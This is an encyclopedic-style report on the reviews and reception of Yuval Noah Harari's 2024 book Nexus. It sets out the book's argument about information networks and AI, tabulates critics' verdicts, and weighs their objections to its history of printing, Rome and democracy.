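# Reviews and reception of Yuval Noah Harari's Nexus (2024)

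## The book and its reviewers

*Nexus* is a 2024 book by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, with the subtitle *A Brief History of Information Networks from the Stone Age to AI*. Harari retells human history in it as a series of changes in how people share information, and treats artificial intelligence (AI) as perhaps the largest of them. Fern Press, an imprint of Penguin Random House, published the 528-page British hardback on 10 September 2024. According to Kirkus Reviews, Random House published the American edition the same day. A Vintage paperback with an afterword followed in 2025.

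Harari trained as a medievalist and teaches at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He became famous with *Sapiens*, a history of the human species published in Hebrew in 2011 and in English in 2014 (The Manila Times, 2024). In *Homo Deus* he considered what technology would do to human goals and morality, and in *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018) he turned to the present and near future. He fears that in this period companies and governments will know people better than they know themselves, according to the New Yorker profile *Yuval Noah Harari's History of Everyone* (2020).

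### Two mistaken views of information

Harari opens *Nexus* by asking why humans, who have accumulated power and knowledge over 100,000 years, are wrecking the climate, stockpiling weapons and building machines that may escape their control. He thinks the fault must lie in the way people are connected, because great power comes only from large numbers of people cooperating. He therefore rejects the explanation in old fables, which is individual pride. In the Greek myth of Phaethon, a boy insists on driving the sun god's chariot and nearly burns the earth. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot stop it.

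The book's main term is the *information network*, a group of people, and now computers, linked by shared stories, documents or data so that they can act together. Harari argues that decent people make terrible decisions when bad information circulates in their network, and he points out that most Germans in 1933 were not psychopaths.

The prologue names two beliefs that Harari rejects. The *naive view of information* holds that enough information leads to truth, and that truth leads to both power and wisdom. People who hold this view know that errors and lies occur, but they expect more information to correct them. In their view, one doctor with one patient may misjudge an epidemic, but thousands of doctors with data on millions of patients probably will not, and if the doctors conspire to hide the truth, open records will expose them. They expect information to correct bad values too, since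 they think a racist is someone who lacks the facts of biology and history. The view also implies that networks built on delusion lose to honest rivals in the long run.

Harari doubts this last step most of all. Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union relied on lies, yet they were among the strongest networks ever built. The Axis came close to winning the Second World War, and the Soviet Union was among the victors.

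Harari finds the naive view in Ronald Reagan's 1989 prediction that the microchip would bring down totalitarian control, in Barack Obama's 2009 remark to a Shanghai audience that freer information makes a society stronger, and in Google's mission to organise the world's information. He accepts that the view is partly right, citing gains in child survival. Goethe's parents and Goethe himself had twelve children between them, of whom three reached adulthood. By 2020, 95.6 per cent of children worldwide were living past fifteen, which Harari says could not have happened without huge amounts of shared medical data.

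The *populist view of information* is the belief that information is only a weapon. In its more extreme versions, there is no objective truth, and everyone uses their own truth to beat rivals. Harari attributes this view to Donald Trump, Jair Bolsonaro and the QAnon conspiracy movement, and traces it through Michel Foucault and Edward Said to Karl Marx. The objection is that if everyone who speaks of truth is really after power, then so are the populists. Some of them reply that people should trust only their own research, but no single person can collect the world's climate data. Others put their faith in scripture or in a leader, so a movement that began by distrusting every elite ends up giving one man all the power.

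Harari's view lies between these positions. He argues that information alone does not produce truth, but that some institutions get closer to it than others, and much of the book is about what sets those institutions apart.

### The argument in three parts

Part I, "Human Networks", fills nearly half of the main text. It opens with the claim that most information serves to "create new realities by tying together disparate things", a phrase Kirkus Reviews quotes, rather than to describe the world. The book counts lies and fantasies as information too, because a false story can bind a million strangers as well as a true one can, and sometimes better. But it argues that stories are not enough. The Bible held the Christian Church together only because church officials selected, edited and copied it. Every large network therefore needs both mythmakers and bureaucrats, whose aims tend to conflict.

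Harari next argues that societies face a trade-off between truth and order. *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari*, a largely hostile review in Reason, summarizes his view that a free flow of information is good for truth but risky for order, while a dictatorship that restricts information gains order and in the end crushes truth. Each society strikes its own balance through the way it collects, distributes and processes information.

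Harari then asks how networks deal with their mistakes. Institutions use *self-correcting mechanisms*, such as elections, independent courts and peer-reviewed journals, to find and repair their own errors. Scientific disciplines have strong mechanisms and the Catholic Church has weak ones. Weak correction can end in disasters such as the witch hunts of early modern Europe. But correction can also destabilise a network from within, and Harari concedes that the Church may be the most successful institution in history despite its weak mechanisms, or even because of them.

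Harari argues that information in a democracy runs along many independent channels, whereas a totalitarian state tries to draw all of it into one hub. In the New York Times review, *Pulling Back the Silicon Curtain*, Duncan (2024) summarizes the thesis more simply, writing that dictatorships care more about controlling data than about testing it, while democracies let citizens check and correct bad data.

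Part II, "The Inorganic Network", turns to the computer. Its main claim, reflected in the title of its first chapter, "The New Members", is that AI joins the network as a member, whereas a printing press was only a channel. Print, radio and television carried stories further and faster, but there was still a person at every link in the chain, as Ball (2024) summarises the point in *Is now the most exciting point in human history?* for The Spectator. Computers can make up stories and make decisions with no person in between.

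Harari's main example is Myanmar in 2016–17, where, he argues, Facebook's algorithms helped to instigate ethnic violence. He takes most of the examples in Part II from the 2010s because he thinks those events are old enough for a little historical perspective. Harari prefers to read "AI" as *alien intelligence*, meaning an intelligence that reaches decisions in ways unlike ours. One example is AlphaGo, a program whose moves at the board game Go baffled master players. Unlike a human official, an AI in the network never needs to sleep, but it can still be badly wrong, and people may be unable to see why.

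Part III, "Computer Politics", is about how different societies might respond to this. Its best-known image is the *Silicon Curtain*, a play on Churchill's Iron Curtain. Harari uses the term for both a divide between humans and the algorithms that govern them and a divide between rival digital blocs, each with its own computers and picture of the world.

Harari's practical conclusion follows from Part I: if societies survive by finding and repairing their mistakes, they must remain able to do the same with their machines' mistakes. Duncan reads the second half of the book as an extended policy brief, in which democracies can still prevent the worst and technology companies must not be left to regulate themselves. Harari would ban bots that pretend to be human, for instance. The book is gloomy but not fatalistic, and Harari repeatedly denies that history is deterministic.

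A reader can accept some steps of the argument and reject others, for example by agreeing that shared fictions hold societies together but still regarding a recommendation algorithm as a tool of the company that runs it. To that reader, AI looks more like a very fast printing press, and the later warnings are much less novel.

### The reviews

Reviews are different from endorsements, the praise that people supply for a book's cover or publicity. *Nexus* had many endorsements, including from the actor Stephen Fry, the former British minister Rory Stewart and, within the AI industry, Mustafa Suleyman and Kai-Fu Lee. Publishers also quote reviews selectively, which makes them seem more favourable. The paperback quotes The New York Times as calling the book "wise and bold", but Duncan wrote this only about parts of it. It also quotes The Guardian's "A superb narrative writer", but in the longer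 extract on the review-collecting site Book Marks, this praise applies to Harari only when he is not engaged in "oracular pontification".

The publisher chose the few words from Science that the paperback quotes, and the table below marks them as a publisher's selection. Penguin also quotes Gillian Tett's review in the Financial Times, but the full text was not accessible, and a phrase quoted in publicity is not enough to establish the review's overall verdict.

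The reviews span about six months, from *Yuval Noah Harari's Apocalyptic Vision* (Immerwahr, 2024), which was circulating two days before publication, to *The Doom Nexus* (Ferguson, 2025). This report takes the verdicts of The Economist and Michael Marshall from extracts in The Week, and those of Killian Fox and Steven Poole from extracts in Book Marks. Justin Smith-Ruiu's entry is less certain because it relies on a Book Marks extract that is only probably from the Washington Post review.

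| Date | Reviewer and outlet | Field | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 (October issue) | Daniel Immerwahr, The Atlantic | Historian | Mixed: arresting, but below *Sapiens* |
| 10 September 2024 | Dennis Duncan, The New York Times | Literary scholar, historian of books | Mixed: weak history, useful AI primer |
| 10 September 2024 | Killian Fox, The Observer | Journalist | Favourable: engrossing, with blind spots |
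| 11 September 2024 | Steven Poole, The Guardian | Author and critic | Mixed: fine storyteller, too oracular |
| September 2024 | Justin Smith-Ruiu, The Washington Post | Philosopher | Probably unfavourable: muddled on AI |
| 2024 | Unsigned, The Economist | – | Favourable: strikingly original |
| 2024 | Michael Marshall, New Scientist | Science writer | Unfavourable: rare insights, sloppy thinking |
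| 28 September 2024 | James Ball, The Spectator | Journalist | Unfavourable: sweeping story, flimsy foundations |
| – | Reason | Libertarian magazine | Unfavourable: entertaining, fails under scrutiny |
| By mid-2025 | Science | Scientific journal | Publisher's extract only: "an important book" |
| 15 March 2025 | Niall Ferguson, own newsletter | Historian | Unfavourable: alarmism on shallow scholarship |

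Leaving Science aside, two of the ten verdicts are favourable, three are mixed and five are unfavourable, if the Smith-Ruiu extract is what it seems to be. Reviews outside the table range even more widely. Kirkus Reviews, an American trade magazine, gave *Nexus* a star, its mark for books of special merit, while The Listener, a New Zealand weekly, ranked it among the worst current books on AI. Even the hostile reviewers tend to grant that Harari can tell a story, but they dispute how well the story supports his claims.

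Reviewers in the same profession did not always agree. The two academic historians differed in degree: Immerwahr found the warning alarming and doubted that it helps anyone avoid the danger, while Ferguson rejected both the scholarship and the alarm. Duncan, who wrote a history of the book index, found the historical half uncontrolled and not especially expert, but the AI half useful. Marshall, a science writer, liked the account of how institutions put holy books together but, in the extracts that The Week prints, found nothing new in the fears about AI. Duncan and Marshall were each harder on the half closer to their own field. Two reviewers are a small sample, but this is roughly what one would expect of a book that covers so many specialisms.

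Politics explains some of the hostility, though probably not most of it. Reason's reviewer dislikes Harari's support for regulation and expert gatekeepers, as one would expect in a libertarian magazine. Ball, writing in the conservative Spectator, objects that Harari builds too much on too little evidence, but a reader of any politics could make that complaint.

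## Praise for the book's breadth, and comparisons with Sapiens and Homo Deus

Nearly every reviewer of *Nexus* commented on its breadth. Some admirers thought this breadth had drawbacks, and some of the harshest critics still enjoyed individual stories.

### What admirers valued

The Economist's reviewer made the fullest case for the book, in the extracts that The Week prints, calling Harari's history of information "strikingly original" for starting from connection rather than truth. *Nexus* was also well timed, coming out eight weeks before the 2024 American presidential election, when the reviewer thought truth and disinformation were "top of mind for voters—and readers". The reviewer also thought the book's huge scale suited its subject. Harari compares today's decisions about AI with those of fourth-century church leaders, who shaped the next 1,600 years when they settled what went into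 the Bible, and he fears the effects of AI will last as long.

Fox admired the way Harari constructs his argument more than the thesis itself. In the extract on Book Marks, Fox writes that readers may reject Harari's historical framing of AI and still be impressed by "the meticulous way he builds it up", largely from vivid examples. Fox treats the book mainly as a diagnosis and a call to action, and thinks it broadly succeeds on those terms.

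Kirkus Reviews gave the book a starred review. Its reviewer thought Harari had successfully followed an earlier bestseller that was hard to match, and recommended that readers faced with the flood of books about AI start with this one. One of the reviewer's examples shows the book's breadth. Harari notes that citizens can amend the United States Constitution, while believers who hold the Bible or the Quran to be infallible have no procedure for amending it, and he draws from this a lesson for anyone who hopes to build an infallible AI.

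In *Out of the loop* (Australian Book Review, 2024), the mathematician and historian of science Robyn Arianrhod found the historical perspective fresh and praised Harari's choice of anecdotes. One describes an Iranian surveillance system that recognises women who are not wearing headscarves in their cars and texts them a warning within seconds, before any official could check it. Arianrhod compared this with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used flawed algorithms to look for welfare cheats. The comparison is Arianrhod's own, but it counts in Harari's favour, since a good synthesis should help readers think about cases the author never mentions. Arianrhod also found that many of the examples were already well known and that Harari sometimes cherry-picks.

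Hostile reviewers liked some of the episodes too. Poole, who disliked Harari's oracular manner, praised the pages on Jews in fascist Romania. The Listener's reviewer, who called much of the book "blather" in a piece on the NZ Herald site, found many of the historical vignettes thought-provoking, including one on how misogynist editing of the Bible harmed women for centuries. Reason's reviewer acknowledged Harari's knack for seeing things from interesting angles. Reviewers agreed much less about whether the episodes add up to a theory.

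### Length and control

Duncan sees *Nexus* as "two separate books, neither brief", the first of which swerves from Assyrian clay tablets to a cholera outbreak, a television version of the *Ramayana*, the Peasants' Revolt and the Holocaust in Romania. Duncan compares reading it to sitting on a plane beside a well-read, over-caffeinated stranger with a theory of everything. Duncan treats the Romanian example as a sign of disorder, while Poole singles out the same subject for praise. Both reactions make sense, since an excellent passage can still leave readers unsure why it appears where it does.

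The Economist's reviewer noticed the same leaps across millennia, often within a few paragraphs, and wrote that some readers would find them invigorating while others might suffer "whiplash". In New Scientist, Marshall complained about the book's quality more than its order, writing that the text "lurches up and down" from incisive points to stretches of banalities.

Other reviewers thought the book was too long for its content. Duncan wished Harari had been more concise, and The Listener's reviewer called it a "bloated tome". Reason's reviewer summed up the thesis in one paragraph and told readers they had "basically just speed-read the book". Tony, an academic blogger at the City University of New York, recommended *Nexus* in *New Book* but told readers interested in AI that they could start at page 191, where Part II begins.

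A reader who follows that advice and starts at page 191 gets Harari's warnings about AI but misses the basis of his case for regulating it, the self-correcting mechanisms discussed in Part I. The complaint about length is harder to answer, because a shorter Part I could have made the same point. Duncan objects that 200 pages of history only loosely prove what most readers already felt, that systems able to correct themselves are better than systems that demand obedience.

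### How the publisher edited the praise

Few of these reservations appear on the cover. Readers can see what was cut from three of the newspaper quotations in the 2025 paperback by comparing them with fuller texts. These are the Book Marks extract from The Guardian's review, Duncan's full review in The New York Times, and a longer Telegraph quotation on the book site LoveReading.

| Newspaper | In the paperback | In the fuller text | What the cut removed |
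|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | "A superb narrative writer" | Harari "can be" one when he is "not in his mode of oracular pontification" | The condition, and Poole's next remark, that pontification must be what Harari's readers want |
| The New York Times | "A useful, well-informed primer . . . Wise and bold" | The primer is the second half, and "It has taken too long to get here". Later: "Parts of *Nexus* are wise and bold" | The complaint about length, and both limits on the praise |
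| The Telegraph | Harari joins the world in "a gleaming shape that inspires and excites" | If the shape "holds only for as long as it takes to read" the book, "dazzled readers should feel themselves well served" | The doubt that the picture lasts, along with a compliment |

The New York Times quotation changes the most, since its ellipsis replaces four whole paragraphs. The Telegraph cut is milder, because that reviewer thought readers would get their money's worth either way. Penguin also made a mistake in the Guardian quotation, which appears on its 2024 page for the book as "A super narrative writer".

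The British paperback and the American publisher's page quote The Economist's phrases in opposite orders. This doesn't change the meaning, but neither version mentions the whiplash. Someone who knew the reviews only from the cover would miss their most common complaint, that the book covers too much too loosely.

### Nexus beside the earlier books

Ball remarks that after covering all of human history in *Sapiens* and humanity's future in *Homo Deus*, Harari had to tackle big ideas in *Nexus* too. Several reviewers asked whether he had any new ones after those two books.

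Immerwahr ranked *Nexus* below *Sapiens* and called it Harari's "grimmest work yet". Immerwahr thinks Harari writes well "at the scale of the species", but jokes that he is Silicon Valley's ideal of a chatbot, who raids libraries and "boils all of history down to bullet points". Immerwahr may have ranked *Nexus* lower because he doubts that so wide a view helps anyone avoid a catastrophe. A wide view suited *Sapiens*, which mostly had to explain how humans came to dominate the planet, but *Nexus* also has to say what legislators should do about particular machines.

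Arianrhod explains most exactly how the books are related. In *Sapiens*, Harari argued that money, freedom and nationhood are "intersubjective", meaning they are useful fictions that exist because people share them. *Nexus* extends this thinking to information. Arianrhod therefore sees *Nexus* as restating ideas from both *Sapiens* and *Homo Deus*, then developing them in a new framework.

Early reviews of Harari's older books show that they contained some of the ideas behind *Nexus*. According to Thornhill's (2016) Financial Times review, *Planet of the apps*, *Homo Deus* already treated history as information processing and claimed that capitalism beat communism because distributed data processing works better than centralised processing. That is close to the contrast between democracies and dictatorships in *Nexus*. *Sapiens* anticipated the idea of self-correction by tracing modern science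 to a willingness to admit ignorance, as a hostile review in the American journal The New Atlantis notes. *Nexus* goes further by trying to make error correction the test of a whole society, and then of its machines. One reviewer on Book Marks calls *Nexus* "almost identical to *Sapiens* in content", with less prehistory and more AI. This is fair about the foundations but overlooks the new use of error correction.

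Ferguson accuses Harari of a different kind of repetition, predicting the same doom in book after book. He calls *Homo Deus* "essentially the same book" as *Sapiens* with less history and more prophecy, and thinks readers bought both for the gloom. He is right that each book ends with humanity in danger, but the passages he quotes describe different dangers, ecological damage in *Sapiens* and information technology in *Homo Deus*. The mood also changes. *Homo Deus* opens by celebrating the retreat of famine, plague and war, and Harari writes there that the age of helplessness before natural epidemics "is probably over", while *Nexus* is gloomy from its first page.

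Poole noticed a change of tone too, and contrasted the apocalyptic passages of *Nexus* with a line in *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* that mocks apocalyptic thinking. If Harari mocked it in 2018, he has not simply repeated one prophecy since 2011. But Jenni Russell, who praised *21 Lessons* in The Times, found "a new and frantic urgency" in the writing and took its message to be that time was running out.

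Russell's description is also relevant to Fox's more generous comparison. Fox reads *Nexus* as an answer to the charge that Harari neglects the present. That charge had some basis, since the 2020 New Yorker profile, in an extract on History News Network, described the "high-altitude, almost nihilistic composure" of *Sapiens*. *Nexus* does deal with the recent past and the present in its chapters on Facebook and surveillance, but *21 Lessons* had already done so six years earlier.

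### Whether the charge of overgeneralising is new

The complaint that Harari covers too much too loosely goes back to the first English reviews of *Sapiens*. The anthropologist Chris Knight (2014), reviewing it for Times Higher Education, called it one of those books about "everything in general, nothing in particular". He suspected "research by Wikipedia", though he admitted this was probably unfair, and he found too much salesmanship in the book. But he also thought people should not ignore its warnings. Ten years later, Immerwahr's verdict on *Nexus* was similarly mixed.

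*Homo Deus* met the same objection. The Economist's review, *Mankind tomorrow* (2016), admired the book's ambition but called it "a glib work", full of "unsatisfactory generalisations". It said Harari moves so fast that the holes in the argument "blur like the spokes of a spinning wheel", but that the book becomes less convincing once the reader stops to think. Ball describes a similar experience of reading *Nexus*, saying that its big ideas sweep readers along until they snag on something, after which it is hard to be captivated again.

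The Economist reviewed Homo Deus harshly and Nexus warmly. Both reviews are unsigned, so the difference may be due more to a change of reviewer than to any improvement in Harari's work.

Critics had made this charge against all three books, so it cannot by itself explain why some of them thought less of *Nexus*. A likelier reason is that Harari now bases more on his generalisations. If he oversimplifies the Stone Age, specialists will object, but there are few other consequences. In *Nexus* he uses such simplifications to argue for present-day laws, so errors in the history could lead to bad policy.

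### Sales

Ball expected readers who had enjoyed Harari's earlier books to enjoy this one, whatever the critics thought, and early sales fit that prediction. *Nexus* entered the American independent bookshops' hardcover nonfiction list at number one in the week to 15 September 2024 (Authorlink, *The Indie Bestsellers List*, 2024) and was number one again in the week to 29 September (American Booksellers Association, 2024). It was second on The New York Times's list of 29 September, behind a book on American presidents by Bill O'Reilly and Martin Dugard (*New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers*, 2024). That book had entered the independents' list at only number 15, which suggests that Harari sold especially well in independent shops.

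*Nexus* fell more quickly on the Publishers Weekly (2024) list dated 30 September, from third place to tenth in its second week. It sold at most 11,658 copies that week, the number sold of the ninth-placed title. Two of the books just above it were new, and the drop may be due as much to them as to fading interest.

There is no reliable sales total for *Nexus* alone. The publisher's figure for all of Harari's books rose from over 45 million copies in 2024 to more than 50 million on the 2025 paperback, and Penguin's page *Yuval Noah Harari* now lists over 55 million. These round numbers include continuing sales of his older books. *Sapiens* had sold 25 million copies by 2024, but it had been out in English for ten years by then.

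## Objections to the history

Reviewers objected in particular to four of Harari's historical claims. He tends to make each claim in a strong version and a milder one, and the objections are more effective against the strong version.

### Whether anyone holds the naive view

Harari spends much of his prologue refuting the idea that free information inevitably yields truth. Poole complains in The Guardian that almost no one believes this.

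This is difficult to settle because Harari describes the naive view in two ways within a few lines. He writes that its "core tenet" is that information is essentially good and that more of it is better. He then adds that, on this view, we are "bound to discover the truth" given enough information and time. Someone can hold the first belief without the second. For example, a doctor can want every drug trial published because more data usually helps, without expecting the public to end up with correct opinions about drugs.

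Most of the people said to hold this view come from Harari's prologue. The Economist's reviewer adds the poet John Milton, in an extract posted on beSpacific, *The information wars are about to get worse, Yuval Noah Harari argues*. Harari attributes the view to Silicon Valley in Nathan Gardels's interview with him for the magazine Noema, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*.

| Witness | Position | Which belief it supports |
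|---|---|---|
| John Milton, 1644 | In open combat, good information drives out bad | Truth wins |
| *The New Englander*, 1858 | The telegraph makes it "impossible" for old prejudices to survive | Close to inevitable truth |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Facebook helps people share more, which promotes understanding | More is usually good |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2024 | Better technology improves nearly every aspect of life | More is usually good, put very strongly |
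| Silicon Valley, in Harari's description | Flood the world with information and truth will float to the surface | Truth wins, but in Harari's words |
| Bill Gates | More information is "always a good thing" (since withdrawn) | More is good, without exception |

Milton comes closest to the belief that Poole thinks almost nobody holds, but he also argued that censors would achieve little because bad ideas would spread even without printing. That argument works even if truth often loses to falsehood. Milton was writing 380 years before *Nexus*, and the telegraph editorial appeared 166 years before it.

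The most useful modern evidence comes from Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, because he admits to a mistake. The paperback's opening pages quote Gates as saying that Harari makes fun of people like him, and that "he's right and I was wrong". The publisher trimmed the remark, but it is still clear enough to show that an influential technologist believed more information was always good, though not that he thought truth was bound to win.

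Harari's description of Silicon Valley would answer Poole if it were accurate, but Harari is paraphrasing people he opposes, and the technologists he quotes by name talk more about understanding and well-being than about truth. So Poole is mostly right about the strong belief, and Harari is right that powerful people held the milder one. The milder belief may matter more anyway, since it is enough for a company to justify building a tool that spreads more information.

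Harari also has an argument that does not depend on who believes what. He tells Gardels that truth takes more work to produce than fiction. A historian of Rome may spend ten years learning Latin, Greek and how to read inscriptions, and must then work out whether an inscription by Augustus is propaganda, while a novelist can write down the first thing that comes to mind. Truth is also complicated and often painful, whereas a storyteller can make fiction as simple and flattering as the audience likes. This is a good reason to expect most extra information to be fiction.

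Harari then overstates his case in the interview, where he says that truth is "bound to lose" if we flood the world with information. This is the reverse of the naive view. The book is more careful. In a passage that readers have saved on Goodreads' *Nexus Quotes* page, he writes only that truth "tends to lose" a completely free fight, and his own example of child survival shows that it can win when doctors and statisticians check the information. This leaves the fairly modest claim that more information does not reliably produce truth unless somebody pays to sort it.

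### Printing, witch-hunts and science

Much of Harari's evidence against the naive view comes from the first centuries of printing. According to the reading notes in Wink (2025), *Information has no essential link to truth*, European printers produced more than 12 million volumes between 1454 and 1500, compared with about 11 million in the previous thousand years. The *Malleus Maleficarum* (1486), a witch-hunting manual, became an international bestseller. Copernicus's *On the Revolutions of the Heavenly Spheres* (1543), which argued that the earth moves round the sun, sold far fewer copies.

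According to Doria's chapter-by-chapter summary, *Nexus, by Yuval Noah Harari*, Harari thinks that printed witch-hunting manuals, confessions and official records together made witches socially real although none existed. He also thinks that science needed more than printing presses, and that it advanced because bodies such as the Royal Society of London (1660) and the French Academy of Sciences (1666) selected and tested claims.

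Poole replies that science accumulates, and so it needed print. Harari argues that print alone was not enough to produce science, since the same presses also printed *The Hammer of Witches*. Both can be right, because print could be necessary for science without being sufficient.

Harari and Poole disagree about whether print played the same role in science as in witch-hunting. Harari treats the two as parallel. In Wink's paraphrase, print caused neither but accelerated both. If Poole is right, the parallel fails, because witch-hunters could manage without a printed record. They needed a frightening story and a willing court, while astronomers needed exact tables that later astronomers could check and improve. Courts in the western Alps were already trying people for witchcraft in the 1420s and 1430s, before Gutenberg printed anything.

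It is probably still too strong to say that astronomers needed print to build on earlier work, since Greek and medieval Islamic astronomers did so with manuscripts. It is safer to say that print made this much faster. The sales comparison is also weak evidence, because Copernicus wrote a technical book, and a small number of competent readers could do more with it than thousands of casual buyers.

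Harari's dates also weaken his side of the argument. Copernicus published 117 years before the Royal Society was founded, and Kepler and Galileo both died before it existed. The academies Harari names therefore cannot have been necessary for the scientific revolution to begin, though they may have been necessary to make its results dependable.

Reason's reviewer reads Harari as defining science by "curation institutions" that reward scepticism and innovation. The reviewer accepts that science has such institutions but denies that they define it. A faculty of moral philosophers would also fit the description, yet the reviewer thinks moral philosophers make no objective progress. In the reviewer's view, the description omits science's insistence on settling disputes with empirical evidence.

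The full passage on Goodreads is better than the reviewer's extract suggests. Harari uses the words about scepticism and innovation to distinguish scientific institutions from religious ones. He then contrasts scientists with conspiracy theorists, who doubt everyone except themselves, and adds that scientists agree on a theory such as evolution only because it has survived intense efforts to disprove it. Part of the objection still stands, because moral philosophers also doubt themselves and try to refute one another's theories, but they usually have no observation that could settle the argument.

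One of Harari's own examples illustrates the gap. The chemist Dan Shechtman discovered quasicrystals, a kind of solid that most experts thought impossible, and the eminent chemist Linus Pauling attacked him for it. Shechtman later won a Nobel Prize. Harari rightly treats this as a case of an institution correcting itself, but the correction was possible because other laboratories could make the crystals and examine them.

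Reason's reviewer suspects Harari of using the prestige of science to bolster other authorities. In the interview with Gardels, Harari does list newspapers and courts alongside universities as institutions that do the hard work of finding the truth. They often do find it, but a judge can rarely rerun the event in dispute, so we can't tell from the record of laboratories how far to trust courts.

### Rome and the size of democracies

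Harari states his claim about large democracies most bluntly in a New York Times essay adapted from the book, which Picciano (2024) reprints in *Yuval Noah Harari asks*. He writes that democracy is a conversation, and that for most of history millions of people had no technology for holding one. Premodern democracies therefore existed only in tribes and in small city-states such as Athens and Rome. In larger states, he argues, the conversation "collapsed" and authoritarian rule was the only alternative. Large democracies became feasible after the rise of the newspaper, the telegraph and the radio.

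Reason's reviewer objects that Harari focuses so much on information networks that he leaves out the usual explanations for the fall of the Roman Republic, such as thwarted land reform and political brinkmanship. The reviewer also suggests that strong information networks helped bring the Republic down. Julius Caesar, a politician who appealed to the common people, needed Romans to remember him during his nine years fighting in Gaul. He wrote his *Commentaries* on the war quickly and rushed them home, where large audiences probably heard them read aloud.

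Harari and the critics both conflate two questions, why the Roman Republic fell and whether a democracy the size of the Roman Empire could have worked at all. Land reform is relevant to the first. It might have saved the Republic in the city of Rome, but it would not have helped a farmer in Spain follow a debate there, let alone join in.

Caesar's dispatches do not refute Harari on the second question either. They let one general address a crowd, which is closer to broadcasting than to conversation. Harari himself says that the telegraph and radio made both modern democracy and modern totalitarianism possible, so his view allows for a well-informed public that ends up with a dictator. But he cannot blame the fall of the Republic on poor communications alone. He more or less concedes this when he tells Gardels that the truth about why it fell is very complicated and involves many factors.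 His sentence about the conversation collapsing is a good example of what Immerwahr, in the summary in The Week, calls his "taste for provocative simplifications".

Reason's reviewer notes that Harari sometimes retreats to the narrower claim that Roman communications could not have supported a mass democracy across the empire. Some evidence supports this claim. Towns went on holding local elections under the emperors, and neighbours could judge the candidates without newspapers. Painted notices recommending candidates survive at Pompeii. Wink quotes one from the book, which says a man deserves office because "He provides good bread".

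In *Yuval Noah Harari's Nexus is poorly reasoned, pompous, deliberately provocative blather* (2024), the New Zealand Listener's reviewer points out that communities have governed themselves through assemblies throughout recorded history, and that the idea of electing representatives goes back to the Roman Republic. The assemblies don't contradict Harari, because they were small. Rome is also a weak example of representation, since its citizens elected magistrates but had to vote in person in the city. But representation in general is a problem for his argument, because millions of voters don't have to converse with one another if they can send delegates to a distant parliament. The lack of an elected parliament may have kept large ancient states from being democratic as much as the lack of newspapers did.

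The early United States is a partial test of whether a large democracy needs modern media. According to figures Wink notes, the country had about 78,000 newspaper subscriptions in 1830 and perhaps a couple of hundred thousand readers. About 1.3 million Americans were eligible to vote in 1824, and some 300,000 did. The country was large and held national elections before the telegraph or radio, and most of its eligible voters probably did not read newspapers. Harari can fairly reply that this was a limited democracy with a limited press. Modern media may well be necessary for *mass* democracy, but the American case suggests that a large republic can get started with much less.

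### Democracy and dictatorship as networks

Harari tells Gardels that information flows through many channels in a democracy and through one hub in a dictatorship, and that this difference is more fundamental than the ethical one. Duncan finds this "sort of obvious-interesting", but "too open to objection and counterexample" to be a useful theory.

Harari's own book contains a counterexample, though Duncan doesn't supply one. The Roman Empire was an autocracy, but Wink's summary of *Nexus* describes it as "highly-distributed", with the local elections at Pompeii as part of the evidence. An emperor could have a rival killed without knowing who supplied the bread in a provincial town. Harari answers that total control of daily life only became possible with modern technology, so Rome was authoritarian but not totalitarian. This distinction is sensible, but it means that the single hub describes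 Stalin's Soviet Union and a few similar states, not dictatorship in general.

Democracies can also concentrate information in a central hub. Harari uses the Manhattan Project to show how many people must cooperate to make an atom bomb. The project employed about 130,000 people in the United States, and very few of them knew what they were making.

Harari is less clear about how well the networks perform than about how they are arranged. He tells Gardels that the West won the Cold War because its distributed system was far more efficient. In *Nexus* he writes, in a sentence that The Listener's reviewer found callous, that the years 1939–41 cannot show that totalitarian networks "necessarily function worse than democratic ones". Both statements may be true, but if centralisation is compatible with early military success and with later economic collapse, something else must explain why one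 happened and then the other. Ball similarly complains that Harari says information defined the Cold War and then gives a conventional account in which many more factors seem to be involved.

Ball traces some of the vagueness to the definition of information in *Nexus* as "whatever connects different points into a network". He objects that a string tied between two pieces of glassware would then be information. The definition also makes one of the book's main claims, that information holds networks together, true by default, because anything that holds them together counts as information. Harari's better examples suggest a narrower definition that would exclude Ball's string, in which information is a signal that changes what the parts of a network do. Music represents nothing, but it can make a crowd march in step, and DNA coordinates chemical processes in trillions of cells without describing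 them, as Doria summarises the argument.

To make the political claim testable, Harari would have to say what to measure and what result would count against him. A researcher could count the courts, newspapers, scientific bodies and other channels in each state that can report an official mistake without permission, then time how long officials take to admit the mistake and repair it. The theory predicts shorter delays where there are more channels, including among states of similar wealth and among dictatorships of different kinds. If states with a single channel were just as quick as those with many, the theory would be wrong.

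Harari makes one such comparison, between two nuclear accidents. The press and independent groups, as well as the government, reported the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Soviet officials suppressed news of the 1986 Chernobyl accident until Swedish scientists detected the radiation. The contrast fits Harari's theory, but it is a single pair of cases that he chose, and Chernobyl was a far worse accident, so its officials had more to hide. The comparison gives some support to the claim that dictatorships are slower to admit mistakes, but much less to the idea that information is what fundamentally separates the two systems.

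### Animal plots and missing markets

Harari thinks people find bureaucracy hard to understand partly because evolution prepared them for other kinds of stories, which he calls "biological dramas". These include sibling rivalry, courtship and the fear of pollution. He traces the cultural obsession with purity to the disgust that protects animals from poison. A reviewer on Book Marks, probably Smith-Ruiu in The Washington Post, calls the section on animal precedents for myths "particularly weak".

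The Listener's reviewer was especially amused by Harari's remark that the *Ramayana*, a Hindu epic, contains little about how kingdoms register property or collect taxes. The reviewer adds that Kafka's *The Trial* and the television comedy *Yes Minister* play on our suspicion of officials without reducing it. Harari mentions such works himself and would expect their audience to distrust officials already. He is probably right that archives are hard to turn into good stories. His evolutionary explanation is much less secure, because animals fight, mate, feed their young and run away, so a writer can find an animal precedent for almost any story.

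Fox, who liked the book, noticed that capitalism is nearly absent from it. Harari does discuss the tens of billions of dollars that Coca-Cola has spent on advertising and a global trade network of 8 billion people, but mostly as examples of what a shared story can do. The omission is odd, because *Homo Deus* had already compared capitalism with communism as ways of processing data.

Harari writes that an unregulated information market "may well prioritize outrage over truth", but he says little about that market in his history of printing. Early printers were businessmen who had to pay for paper, and a witch-hunting manual sold better than a treatise on planetary motion. Their need to make money explains the success of *The Hammer of Witches* at least as well as the idea that information connects people.

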